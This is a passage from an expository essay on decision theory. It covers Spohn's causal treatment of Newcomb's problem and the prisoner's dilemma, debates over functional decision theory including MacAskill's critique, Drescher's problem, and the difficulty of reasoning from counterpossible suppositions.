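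Spohn removes the hidden cause from the graph and draws an arrow from the agent's decision situation to the prediction. The decision then causes both the act and the prediction. If the agent decides to take one box, the predictor will probably have filled box B, so taking one box has the higher expected value, as it does under FDT. Since every arrow in this graph represents ordinary causation, Spohn, who had defended taking both boxes since the 1970s, argues that even a causal decision theorist should take one box.

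Spohn's approach also separates the predictor case from the lesion case. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and lung cancer, he thinks a person who wants to smoke should do so. If the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking, he thinks she should neither smoke nor have the desire. The answer depends on whether the agent's decision situation causes what she cares about, which Spohn can determine with an ordinary causal graph.

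The difficulty is that the decision must come before the prediction. Spohn prepares for this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain-reading device checks her intention, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. If she leaves the decision until noon, she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she cannot honestly intend to. Spohn replies that she can decide before midnight and refuse to reconsider. Her decision would then cause both the payment and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness.

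In Newcomb's problem, the agent may first hear about the boxes after the predictor has left. Spohn suggests that she can discover on reflection that she was committed to one box all along, simply by being rational. He compares this to believing that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. The account is most plausible when the predictor has observed the agent's reasoning over a long period. If the predictor's information came from somewhere else, the agent's early commitment would not have caused the prediction. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at taking one box, but by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal graph.

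### Can decisions be entangled?

The prisoner's dilemma is harder for a causal account, because each player's decision must be connected with another player's. *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003) introduces a type of equilibrium for this purpose. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion in game theory, neither player can do better by changing only her own behaviour. In a dependency equilibrium, each player's probabilities for the other's choice may vary with her own choice, and she chooses what is best given those probabilities.

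A player might think the other is 99% likely to cooperate if she herself cooperates, and 1% likely if she defects. Her expected payoff would then be $990,000 from cooperating and $11,000 from defecting, so joint cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium. But the calculation doesn't explain why she should have those probabilities. They seem to require each player's act to cause the other's, which would be a causal loop.

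Spohn tries to avoid the loop by connecting the players' decision situations rather than their acts. He treats these situations as extended in time, so that influence can pass back and forth between them. Such influence is easy to imagine between two people who can read each other's intentions before they act. He grants that representing isolated prisoners without this connection leads to joint defection.

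Yet Spohn also says that the prisoners should see their decisions as entangled even if they have never communicated, as long as they share an insight into what rationality requires. In an invented dialogue, he asks why people should not be entangled if photons can be. The comparison doesn't help much, since physicists prepare photons in a joint physical state and the prisoners have none. Spohn concedes that relying on a shared insight without signals may be a mysterious part of his account.

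Max Albert and R. A. Heiner, whom Spohn calls his closest allies, avoid this mystery by supposing that players give off signals about how they are disposed to choose, and that evolution favours players who cooperate when they receive the right signal. The signals provide an ordinary causal connection, but the account does not apply to twins who cannot receive each other's signals. Some philosophers rely instead on a "mirror principle", according to which people in the same decision situation act alike. Only joint cooperation and joint defection are then possible, so both players should cooperate. Spohn accepts the conclusion but finds the argument too quick. Joint defection would also satisfy the principle, and the principle is hard to apply when the players' situations differ.

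Without signals, Spohn's prisoners are connected only by shared reasons that lead both to the same conclusion. This is very close to saying that they compute the same function. Spohn's theory therefore offers a causal alternative to the logical link when people can influence each other's decisions, but not when two isolated people merely reason alike.

### FDT′ and the source of the predictor's model

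Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a proposal much like the contingent readings, which they call FDT′. Under FDT′, an agent whose actual decision function is *d* considers how well she would do if she used each of a set of other functions, then does whatever the best one recommends. She never has to suppose that *d* has an impossible output.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor in Newcomb's problem models the agent's actual decision function, *d*. If the agent imagines using *f*, a function that takes one box, while the predictor still models *d*, the contents of box B depend on what *d* would do, so switching to *f* cannot fill the box. To keep the prediction accurate, she must imagine that all predictors of *d* predict as if *d* behaved like *f*. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she is again supposing that *d* behaves differently from how it does.

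This objection is weaker if the predictor obtained her model by scanning the agent's brain. If the agent had already been using *f* before the scan, the scanner would have recorded *f*, and the predictor would have modelled *f*. The agent can therefore suppose that her design was different before the scan, and ordinary causes will change the prediction, without her having to imagine *d* behaving like another function. The same is true if the predictor learned about the agent by observing her.

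If a manufacturer built the agent from a blueprint and the predictor's model came from the same blueprint, the blueprint is a common cause of the agent and the model. A change in the agent alone, such as a wrongly installed part, would not affect the prediction, but a different blueprint would change both the agent and the prediction. The agent can suppose a different blueprint without imagining anything impossible, but she again has to explain why she may suppose that and not a different lesion. The natural answer is that the blueprint specifies how she makes decisions, while the lesion does not. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish predictors from lesions in much the same way. A causal account can therefore avoid impossible suppositions here, but it needs something like their distinction to choose the right cause.

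No common cause can explain the correlation if the predictor never had any information about the agent. Suppose a mathematician on the other side of the universe studies decision functions for their own sake and works out the output of *d*. Nothing that led the agent to use *d* also led the mathematician to study it. If the agent had used *f*, or if her manufacturer had followed another blueprint, the mathematician would still have worked out the same output for *d*.

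| Case | Relevant physical connection | What happens to the other party if only the agent's design is different |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor scanned the agent's brain | From the agent's design to the prediction | The prediction changes |
| Experimenters copied the agent | From the original's design to the copy's | The copy changes if the agent is the original, but the original stays the same if she is the copy |
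| One factory made both twins | From the factory to both designs | The other twin stays the same |
| A manufacturer's blueprint gave the predictor her model | From the blueprint to the agent and the model | The prediction stays the same |
| A distant mathematician studied the same function | None | The mathematician's result stays the same |

The innards approach needs no logical link to give the same advice as FDT for scanned brains and for originals that know they are being copied. Schwarz's and Kocurek's readings can do the same for a scanned brain, as can Spohn's theory if the agent was already committed when the scan took place. In the factory and blueprint cases, a common cause explains the frequency correlations across many twins or many agents, but appealing to that cause gives FDT's advice only if the agent may suppose a change in it as well as in herself.

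The remaining cases are the distant mathematician, the two species that reached the same function separately, and any agent who is certain which function she uses and would keep it whatever it recommended. In the first two cases, there is no relevant common cause that we could suppose had been different. In the third, the agent holds fixed what the contingent readings would change. These cases are far from ordinary life. An agent can inspect a factory's records to learn whether it made a twin with her design, but she could not learn from any such record that a stranger on the other side of the universe computes her function. To believe that, she would need some general reason to expect other minds to reason as she does, and a standard for how similar their reasoning must be.

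## When are two systems logically linked?

Yudkowsky and Soares's definition requires two systems to compute the same function, as two working calculators clearly do. Minds are rarely so alike, and most people who predict a choice are not copies of the person who makes it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that most predictors do not use the agent's algorithm, that FDT's advice would flip at some arbitrary point in the range of cases between a lesion and a predictor, and that no fact settles which algorithm a physical process runs. Abram Demski, who researches related decision theories, replied at length in the comments.

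### Predictors who do not model the agent

A Newcomb problem requires only a predictor who does better than chance. An EDT agent who thinks the predictor is right 51% of the time values taking one box at $510,000 and taking both at $491,000. A predictor could easily reach that accuracy in many ways. MacAskill suggests that Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, so the predictor would need to know only where the agent comes from. The predictor might also know what the agent chose on earlier occasions, or might paint the transparent box green because green is the agent's favourite colour and she will struggle to leave it behind. None of these predictors runs or represents the agent's algorithm. MacAskill concludes that FDT would take both boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, although the intuition for taking one box was supposed to motivate the theory.

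Demski replies that FDT may take both boxes in such cases and would be right to do so. He distinguishes problems in which the agent's act is evidence about the contents of box B from problems in which the contents depend on her decision function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* had already accepted taking both boxes when the predictor looks only at eye colour.

The example of the Scots supports FDT more than it seems to. Suppose that equal numbers of Scots and English people play, that 70% of the Scots and 30% of the English take one box, and that the predictor fills box B only for Scots. The million goes to 70% of the people who take one box and 30% of those who take both, but no player's choice affects whether she gets it. As a commenter on MacAskill's note observed, an English player can leave only with $1,000 or with nothing, and taking one box will not get him the million. Even an EDT agent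 takes both boxes if she knows her nationality and the predictor's rule, because her nationality screens off her choice from the contents of box B.

The theories disagree only when the agent knows less.

| What the agent knows | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her nationality and the predictor's rule | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The rule, but not her nationality | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
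| Only that the predictor has been right 99% of the time | One box | Both boxes | One box, unless she is nearly sure that the predictor has no model of her |

The last entry follows from a short calculation. Let s be the agent's probability that the predictor used a 99% accurate model of her decision function. If so, she gains $979,000 by taking one box. If not, she assumes that the contents have nothing to do with her function, and taking one box costs her $1,000. Her expected gain is

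s × $979,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000,

which is positive whenever s exceeds 1/980, or about 0.1%. MacAskill may be right that most ways of predicting people involve no model of their reasoning. But FDT recommends both boxes only to agents who are almost certain that they face a predictor of that kind.

The concession still weakens the argument for FDT. MacAskill points out that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Its appeal comes largely from the fact that people who take one box leave rich, and in the table's second row they are also richer on average. Under FDT, the agent there should nevertheless take both boxes because nothing she decides affects the contents, which is the same reason causal decision theorists give in the original problem. A defender of FDT therefore has to rely on the claim that the contents sometimes depend on the agent's function,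 rather than on the wealth of people who take one box. MacAskill complains that nobody has explained when the contents do depend on it, and he regards FDT as incomplete until somebody does.

Demski answers that CDT has a similar gap, because it takes the causal structure of a problem as given. He also doubts that causal structure is always easier to discover than logical links. A robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself sees the simulation match every move. It might more easily infer that it controls the simulation than discover that the two run on separate computers with no causal connection. The example is good evidence that an agent could learn about logical links from experience. It is weaker evidence that CDT and FDT are equally incomplete, because an outside experimenter could show there is no causal link by jamming the robot's arm and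 seeing the simulation carry on as before, but nobody has described a comparable test for a logical link.

### Past behaviour and the choice of source code

A person's past choices are a harder case than her nationality, because they come from the same reasoning as her next choice. One defender of FDT thought this case showed that Yudkowsky and Soares had defined subjunctive dependence too narrowly, and proposed a replacement. The defender imagines a designer who picks the program an agent will run. A prediction depends on the agent to the extent that it relies on correlations the designer's choice of program cannot break. If most blue-eyed agents take both boxes, the designer can still give a blue-eyed agent a program that takes one, and a prediction based on her eye colour will then be wrong. But the designer can't separate a program from its record of past choices, because a different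 program would have left a different record.

Another defender objected that the original definition already covers past behaviour. Suppose the predictor has watched the agent play 100 games, and fills box B if she took one box in more than half of them. Her earlier selves computed the same function that she computes now, so its output determines their choices as well as hers. She finds the million if the output is "take one box", and only the $1,000 if it is "take both boxes". Her earlier choices depend subjunctively on the function, and they caused the prediction in the ordinary way.

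This answer works only if every game gives the function the same input. A player who keeps count can take one box in the first 100 games and both in the next, and a single function can produce that sequence because its output can depend on the game's number. The second defender noted that an FDT agent could exploit this predictor by taking one box in slightly more than half of her games, which would keep box B full and earn her an average of almost $1,000,500 a game. The new definition's author replied that an agent who can change her strategy in this way should not regard the prediction as dependent on her present choice, and thought the new wording made this clearer.

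The second defender also objected that the new definition mentions only predictors, although subjunctive dependence also holds between calculators, which predict nothing. He added that he had not yet seen a significant decision problem that the new definition covered and the old one did not.

Some problems, however, are covered only by the old definition. The designer's choice, like setting an agent's internals, acts through ordinary causes, so it cannot change what a twin from the same factory or the distant mathematician does. Under the new definition, neither depends on the agent. The new definition therefore gives a clear test for scanned brains and observed behaviour, but it does not cover the cases for which a causal account was not enough.

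### From a lesion to a predictor in small steps

The new definition is useful in one respect, because it lets dependence come in degrees. MacAskill objects that without degrees, FDT has to draw a sharp line where the world has none. He describes a physical process S, such as a lesion, that tends both to make people take one box and to put money in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes, just as it recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Now suppose S puts the money there through another agent, who examines S and fills the box if she sees that S will make the person take one box. MacAskill expects FDT to switch to recommending one box, and finds it arbitrary that an intermediary should matter so much.

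He then describes cases in between. The intermediary might understand only part of what she is doing, or none of it. Or S might become slightly more complicated at each step until it amounts to a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would have to change the right choice from taking two boxes to taking one.

Another commenter, who worked at the research institute that developed FDT, denied that the intermediary makes the difference. If she fills the box whenever she finds the lesion, the lesion would be there whatever the agent's function outputs, so FDT still takes both boxes. It switches to one box only if the intermediary works out from S what the function will output.

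A recent variant of the smoking lesion supports this reply. In it, an algorithm checks whether a person has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. The critic who devised it was attacking the idea that an FDT agent should consider every correlation between her own algorithm and other algorithms. An agent who did so would refrain from smoking, which FDT was designed not to recommend. The variant shows that an algorithm that influences her decision is logically linked to it only if the algorithm also represents that decision.

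But this only moves the line MacAskill describes. His series of cases can just as well start with an intermediary who looks for a lesion and end with one who works out the agent's decision, with others in between who work out part of it.

A different reply is that sharp changes in advice are common. Someone choosing between two hotels will switch at a precise point if the price of one rises a penny at a time. Demski adds that an option worth 1 beats an option worth 0.999, and that CDT's advice can also flip after a tiny change in causal structure. But when the traveller switches, the two hotels are almost equally good. If subjunctive dependence is all or nothing, the value of taking one box rather than two jumps from −$1,000 to +$979,000 in a single step.

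Degrees of dependence would remove that jump. If s in the formula above stands for a degree of dependence instead of a probability, the advantage of taking one box over taking both rises smoothly with s, from −$1,000 to +$979,000. The advice still changes when s is about 0.001, but the options are nearly equal in value there, as the hotels were.

Demski gives an example of how dependence could be partial. Suppose the agent is one of the 10% of Scots who read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale helps explain why she takes both boxes. If she imagines taking one box, she should perhaps imagine that the other readers do too. Suppose all the readers now take both boxes, and the predictor surveys the Scots and fills the box with a probability equal to the share who take one. Taking one box then raises that probability by 0.1, which is worth $100,000 to her and costs only $1,000. If the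 predictor instead goes by the majority, a 10-point change makes a difference only when the Scots are almost evenly divided.

The example measures dependence by counting the readers whose choices depend on the agent's function, but each choice still either depends on it or doesn't. A complete answer to MacAskill would need a measure of how far one person's reasoning depends on another's when the two are similar but not identical. A critic of FDT asks how far an agent's decision determines the decisions of her brother, of an almost exact copy of her, or of the next version of the same AI model. The obvious measure, how much her choice changes the probability of theirs, is the one EDT uses, and it would also count the correlations in the Scots and lesion cases as dependence.

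An agent can still act sensibly without a measure. If she is unsure whether a predictor's method counts as modelling her, she can assign a probability to that possibility, and her expected values will again change smoothly. This assumes there is a fact about whether the method counts as modelling her.

### Which algorithm does a calculator run?

MacAskill doubts that there is such a fact even when two systems seem to be doing exactly the same thing. He imagines a foreign calculator identical to ours, except that it shows a minus sign whenever we would expect none and omits it whenever we would expect one.

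| Keys pressed | Ordinary calculator | Foreign calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 6288 + 1048 | 7336 | −7336 |
| 5 − 8 | −3 | 3 |

MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that displays the same answers with the opposite sign. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out each answer and then reverses its sign, so the two machines run different algorithms. If the sign marks positive numbers in the foreign country, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and only our interpretation determines which description is right. The same would be true of a predictor's simulation in Newcomb's problem. On one reading of its symbols, it runs the agent's algorithm and she should take one box, while on another it runs a different algorithm and she should take both.

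The physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica (2023) similarly argues that what we believe any computer does is our convention, which seems objective only because we anchor it in the user interface.

However, the foreign calculator does not make any decision indeterminate. Suppose both machines are about to multiply 678 by 987, and an observer knows only that the ordinary one will show 669186 or 669168. She can be sure the foreign one will show the same digits after a minus sign. She will make the same bets on the displays whatever she thinks the minus sign means. A reply to MacAskill makes this point about an agent whose simulation writes "deux boîtes" where she writes "two-box". The two processes have the same structure, and it does not matter whether we call them the same algorithm.

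The same reasoning applies to the predictor's money. Suppose the simulation ends by switching a lamp on or off, and the predictor fills box B only if the lamp is off. The agent needs to know which state of the lamp goes with which of her choices, and deciding to call a lit lamp "one box" does not change whether box B contains the money.

An example from a later discussion shows how an agent could work out that it is logically linked to another agent without first deciding which algorithms are the same. Two artificial agents play the prisoner's dilemma, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Their programming languages are identical except that capital and small letters swap roles. One agent supposes that its program cooperates. It can exchange "red" and "blue" throughout the steps of that computation and check that every step is still valid. It can then prove that translating a program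 from one language to the other never changes what the program does, and conclude that the other agent cooperates too.

An agent therefore needs a reliable translation between the states of the two systems, but there may be too many translations. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that ordinary physical objects can be matched with any simple program. For example, a rock's exact physical state changes from minute to minute. If we label its states in the first, third and fifth minutes "A" and those in the second, fourth and sixth "B", the rock has apparently run a program that alternates between states A and B.

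MacAskill describes what this would mean for FDT if the process underlying some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm. When she imagined a different output, she would also have to imagine a different economy, and that change might matter far more than the boxes. Demski agrees that a successful theory must avoid this consequence, and calls it one of the main obstacles to finding such a theory.

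The philosopher David Chalmers answered Putnam in 1996 by arguing that a system carries out a computation only if it would also have gone through the right states from other starting points and with other inputs. Separate parts of the computation must also correspond to separate parts of the system. A calculator meets these conditions, because pressing a different key would change its internal states and its display as arithmetic requires. The rock does not, because its labels cover only what actually happened during the six minutes.

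By this standard, part of the economy matches the agent's algorithm only if it would respond to other inputs as her algorithm does. Being able to label its history to fit is not enough. Such a match is very unlikely to arise by accident, but if one did exist, perhaps because a bank used a copy of her program to make its investments, the economy would be linked to her decision in FDT's sense, and an FDT agent should take that into account. Chalmers accepts that one system can carry out several computations at once, and needs to deny only that every system carries out every computation.

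Stoica describes a program that computes the result for one input and then decodes it into the results for all other possible inputs. This seems to be a harder case, but a decoding can exist without giving anyone new information. We can turn one product, 669,186, into the product of 451 and 823 by subtracting 298,013, but we must first work out both products to find the number to subtract. The foreign calculator is different, because someone who has never done the multiplication can still translate its display.

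Chalmers's conditions are causal, but they concern what happens inside each system, so they can apply to a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares introduced as an alternative to causal dependence. Two calculators on opposite sides of the universe can each meet the conditions without any signal between them or relevant common origin. The link between them is then a similarity between their causal structures, much like the half-life that two distant samples of an isotope share.

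An account of computation leaves part of the definition of subjunctive dependence unexplained. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a machine would do if the function it computes had a different output for the same inputs. An engineer can't set up that situation, but can test what the machine would do with different inputs, which is what Chalmers asks.

Demski has two further replies to the charge of indeterminacy. The first is that logical links might also be partly subjective, since people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief already accept that a decision problem can look different to different agents. He admits that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. The second is that we need facts about computation for other reasons, because he believes that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are taking place in it. This reply will persuade only people who share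 his view of the mind.

### Related computations and Drescher's problem

The replies about foreign calculators suggest that one computation depends on another if supposing an output for the second lets us infer something new about the output of the first. Yudkowsky gave roughly this definition when the computer scientist Gary Drescher asked him what dependence means in TDT. In the best case, each possible output of one computation fixes the exact output of the other. For example, 678 × 988 is a different computation from 678 × 987, but its output must be larger by 678. If the smaller product is 669186, the larger is 669864, and if the smaller were 669168, the larger would be 669846. When one output doesn't fix the other exactly, Yudkowsky suggested, the agent might have to use probabilities.

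In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Drescher showed that the test is too broad. He used a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. An infallible simulator works out whether the agent takes only box B if she sees the million in it. A second device checks whether a very distant digit of π is 0. The agent knows the digit's position but can't calculate its value, so she assigns a probability of 0.1 to its being 0. The predictor puts the million in box B if exactly one of two things is true: she takes only box B on seeing the million, or the digit is 0.

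Suppose she sees the million. If she takes only box B, the digit can't be 0, because then both conditions would hold and the box would be empty. If she takes both boxes, the digit must be 0. So by Yudkowsky's test, the digit of π depends on her decision. In her reasoning, she treats box B as full whichever choice she makes and lets the digit vary with that choice. She concludes that she would get $1,001,000 from both boxes and $1,000,000 from box B alone, so she takes both.

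The next table shows why this is a mistake by TDT's own standards, assuming that she takes both boxes whenever she sees that box B is empty.

| What she does if she sees the million | Digit is not 0 (probability 0.9) | Digit is 0 (probability 0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $900,100 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $101,000 |

An agent who takes both boxes when she sees the million will see it only one time in ten. Her decision and the digit are related only among the cases in which the box is full, so the apparent dependence is a selection effect, like the correlation between anxiety and body weight.

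Yudkowsky saw two possible repairs. One was to build a complete graph of which mathematical facts make which others true. The other, which he preferred, was to treat facts an agent learns by observing the world differently from facts she learns by mathematical reasoning. The full box would then be a physical effect of both her decision and the digit, and changing her decision would change the box but not the digit.

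Drescher doubted that observation and reasoning could be kept distinct. Someone who reads a theorem on the screen of an automatic theorem prover observes a physical object and also learns the result of mathematical reasoning. Similarly, a predictor who had simulated the whole universe could tell the agent that the box contains a million dollars, as a mathematical fact about the universe's laws and initial conditions. The agent would then face the same problem even with her eyes closed.

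In reply, Yudkowsky suggested that one computation controls another only if we can connect them without anyone having already carried out the first. He gave the example of an agent who learns from a reliable informant that her choice in the prisoner's dilemma will match Agent X's. Agent X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and the informant might have simulated both and compared the results. The agent would then have no reason to cooperate, because "Defect" would still be written on the paper. But if she examines two programs and sees that they must give the same output, before anyone knows what it is, the programs are genuinely linked. Some readers of Drescher's post disagreed about the piece of paper. One argued that the agent should cooperate, because the informant's report leaves only joint cooperation and joint defection as possibilities. This argument repeats the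 mirror principle, which would imply that she controls a note someone wrote before she began to think.

Yudkowsky warned that without such a rule, an agent's decision would be linked to everything, including the price of fish. Someone who already knew the decision and the price could always find a true statement that combined them and use it to infer one from the other.

FDT's formula avoids Drescher's result in another way, by not updating on the full box. Before the agent looks, she learns nothing about the digit by supposing that she will take one box, so she arrives at the averages in the table and takes only box B. But the test itself still counts the digit as dependent for anyone who knows that the box is full. Yudkowsky conceded that his rule looked somewhat ad hoc. He also saw a difficulty with preferring to change the decision and keep the digit, because the output of the agent's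 decision computation is as fixed a mathematical fact as any digit of π, and supposing that either is different makes the model equally inconsistent.

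## What does it mean to suppose that a computation came out differently?

An FDT agent compares what would happen if her decision function gave one output with what would happen if it gave another. A function has only one output for a given input, so all but one of these suppositions are impossible, and the conditionals that begin with them are counterpossibles.

The usual theory of conditionals does not help with counterpossibles, because it makes all of them true. Under this theory, "if A were true, B would be true" is true when B holds in the possible situations where A holds that are most like the actual one. If A is impossible, there are no such situations, so the conditional is true whatever B is. "If 6288 + 1048 were 7436, both calculators would show 7436" is then true, but so is "if 6288 + 1048 were 7436, both calculators would show 12".

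Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account to replace it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* admits the same and sets one requirement for any future account: if one copy of a function had a different output, every other copy would too. This requirement means that the twins' choices would change together, but it doesn't specify what else would change.

### Open questions and known falsehoods

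Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians already reason comfortably about claims that may be impossible. Their example is the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. It was unproved when they wrote. Mathematicians can work out what would follow if it were false, for instance that there would be a largest such pair. If the conjecture is true, they are reasoning from an impossibility.

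However, being unsure whether a claim is true is different from supposing it is true while knowing it is false. Before the observer of the calculators multiplies 678 by 987, she can suppose that the product is 669168 and conclude that both displays will show it. Nothing she has worked out conflicts with this. Once she notices that 8 × 7 = 56, she knows that the product ends in 6. To suppose that it is 669168, she must then decide which of her beliefs about arithmetic to give up. She might imagine that 8 × 7 ends in 8, or that the last digits of two numbers no longer determine the last digit of their product. Either change would affect many other calculations, and she has no rule for choosing between them.

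Probability theory also treats the two cases differently. The probability of A given B is p(A and B) / p(B). While the observer gives 669168 a probability of 0.5 of being the product, she can use this formula to work out what to expect if it is. When she gives it a probability of 0, the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some supporters of FDT hope to extend conditional probabilities to logical sentences known to be false, but they know of no definition that does so. Logical induction does not supply one either, since it deals with sentences whose truth the reasoner does not yet know.

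The comparison with mathematicians fits the beginning of an agent's deliberation better than the end. At the beginning, she doesn't know what her function will output, so she is like the observer before the multiplication. But an FDT agent who has followed the reasoning in Newcomb's problem is almost certain that she will take one box, and she must still be able to say what would have happened if her function had output "take both boxes".

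Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that she doesn't need a theory of every counterpossible, only answers to narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change if her function had a different output. They add that people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them. This is true, but people may be doing something easier than reasoning about counterpossibles. A borrower who thinks "if I were someone who never repaid debts, she would not have lent me the money" is imagining that he had a different character, which is possible.

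### Schwarz's three worries

Mathematicians sometimes reason from claims they know to be false. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together and add 1. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of those primes, so it must be prime, but it is larger than the supposed largest prime. This contradiction shows that the supposition was false.

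Schwarz observes that in such a proof, mathematicians accept anything they can derive from the supposition, including a contradiction. If an FDT agent did the same, she could derive anything. If 6288 + 1048 were 7436, then 7336 and 7436 would be equal, since the sum is also 7336. Subtracting 7336 from both gives 0 = 100, and multiplying by 10,000 gives 0 = 1,000,000. A box with $0 in it would then contain $1,000,000. An agent who reasoned this way could prove that box B was both empty and full, so she could not compare the outputs of her function.

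Schwarz's second worry is that the agent's probabilities would become incoherent. When she supposes that her function has an output it does not have, she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the function does not have that output. Probability theory requires her to be certain of whatever follows from her certainties, so she would have to be certain both that the function has the output and that it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed support from a theorem by James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximizing expected value from simpler conditions on preferences and beliefs. Schwarz objects that the theorem applies only to suppositions that leave the probabilities coherent.

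His remaining worry is about which of the function's other outputs stay the same when we suppose that one is different. Suppose that FDT recommends picking up a $10 bill, and that in a different problem it recommends that a stranger keep his million dollars rather than give it to the agent. If the agent supposes that FDT recommends leaving the bill, it is unclear whether she should also suppose that it still recommends that the stranger keep his money. If that recommendation changed too, she ought to leave the bill to get the million. Schwarz adds that philosophers understand suppositions about particular events at particular times fairly well, but have no good models for supposing that a general rule were different, even when the rule could have been different.

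In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill extends the worry from other outputs to the whole physical world. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so when he imagines the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines one without atoms or electrons, and so without anything of value. If this is what an FDT agent should imagine, every output except the actual one leads to a worthless world, and she will approve of whatever she was going to do anyway. MacAskill recognizes that Yudkowsky and Soares want her to imagine something else, but says that they have not explained how.

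### Two replies from Kocurek

On the contingent reading proposed by Kocurek, most agents do not have to suppose anything impossible. The exceptions are agents who are certain which algorithm they have and stay certain whatever output they suppose it produces. Kocurek notes that defenders of FDT often ask what FDT recommends rather than what the agent's algorithm recommends, which suggests that these defenders have agents of this kind in mind.

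Artificial agents that can read their own source code may fit this description better than people do, but access to the code is not enough. A program that knows exactly what code it runs can still suppose that its programmers had written something else, just as a person who knows her height can imagine being taller. The program needs counterpossibles only if it also keeps its code fixed when it supposes a different output.

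For agents who do need them, Kocurek answers the worry about probabilities by distinguishing the agent's logical vocabulary from the theorist's. His example is an intuitionist, a logician who does not accept "A or not A" for every sentence A. She may be less than certain of "A or not A" as she understands "not". A theorist who uses ordinary logic can still say that, in every scenario the intuitionist considers, her sentence A either is true or fails to be true. That statement has probability 1 because "either" and "fails" are the theorist's words and follow ordinary logic.

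Similarly, an FDT agent might suppose that a sentence and its negation are both true. In the agent's language, both then have probability 1. But for the theorist, the sentence is true in every scenario the agent is considering, so it has probability 1 of being true and probability 0 of not being true. These add up to 1, as the axioms require.

This shows that impossible suppositions need not violate the probability axioms, as long as the theorist applies the axioms to scenarios rather than to the agent's own inferences. The agent can still be certain of the axioms of arithmetic but uncertain of something that follows from them. The observer of the calculators was in the same position before she did the multiplication, so this problem is not unique to FDT. But Kocurek's distinction does not determine which probabilities the agent should have, so the agent could equally suppose that her function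 outputs "take both boxes" while the prediction stays the same.

### Three kinds of theory

Philosophers have developed three kinds of theory that could give more definite answers. The kind closest to the usual theory of conditionals adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. In one impossible world, 6288 + 1048 might be 7436 while 0 is still not 1. The truths of an impossible world need not include all their logical consequences, so the agent can no longer derive whatever she likes. To evaluate a counterpossible, she looks at the impossible worlds most similar to the actual world.

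It is hard to say what makes one impossible world more similar to ours than another. In one impossible world, the sum is 7436 and both calculators show 7436. In another, the sum is 7436 but every physical object is exactly as it actually is, so both calculators show 7336. This physical match seems a good reason to call the second world more similar to ours. But if it is more similar, the displays do not subjunctively depend on the sum.

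Other philosophers extend causal graphs by adding variables for facts that could not have been different. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley do this in their account of the 13-year cicadas, and the logical node is also such a variable. An agent can then evaluate a counterpossible by setting the variable and following the arrows, without looking for a most similar world.

Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak developed another approach, which treats a counterpossible as a change in what words mean. Many mathematicians once counted 1 as a prime number. Under today's definition 1 cannot be prime, yet "if 1 were prime, there would be five primes below 10" is easy to understand and true. We evaluate it by temporarily adopting the older meaning of "prime". Kocurek and Jerzak proved that, for simple conditionals, this method produces the same logic as impossible worlds.

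Suppose a machine was built to print all the primes below 10, and imagine that 1 were prime. The machine would still print four numbers if we keep its wiring fixed, but it would print five if we keep fixed that it prints every prime. FDT needs the second answer, because its agents suppose that a reliable predictor would still be reliable if their function had a different output. Kocurek's method allows both answers because it pairs a new interpretation with a suitable world. He says that context determines which combinations are reasonable, and acknowledges that the problem of counterpossibles therefore remains.

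He also doubts that a single ordering of worlds or a single graph would suit every case. Artificial agents might instead learn which graphs bring them the most value in a range of typical problems. This could produce useful graphs, but the training would compare agents that actually use different decision functions, so it would not show what would have happened if one function had given an impossible output.

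### Setting the node

In the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares use for Newcomb's problem, the impossibility of the supposition matters little once someone has drawn the arrows. Suppose the agent's function actually outputs "take one box" and she wants to evaluate "take both boxes". She sets the logical node to "take both boxes" and follows the arrows. She then takes both boxes, the predictor has probably left box B empty, and the expected value is again $11,000.

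She never tries to prove that the function has the new output, so she never reaches a contradiction. The new probabilities are also ordinary, because each variable still has exactly one value in each scenario. But the result depends on which arrows leave the node. The table compares three graphs for the same boxes.

| Arrows from the logical node | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | FDT's advice |
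|---|---|---|---|
| To the act and the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
| To the act only, with box B equally likely to be full or empty | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both boxes |
| To the act, the prediction and the stock market, where the output "take both boxes" would add $2,000,000 to her savings | $990,000 | $2,011,000 | Both boxes |

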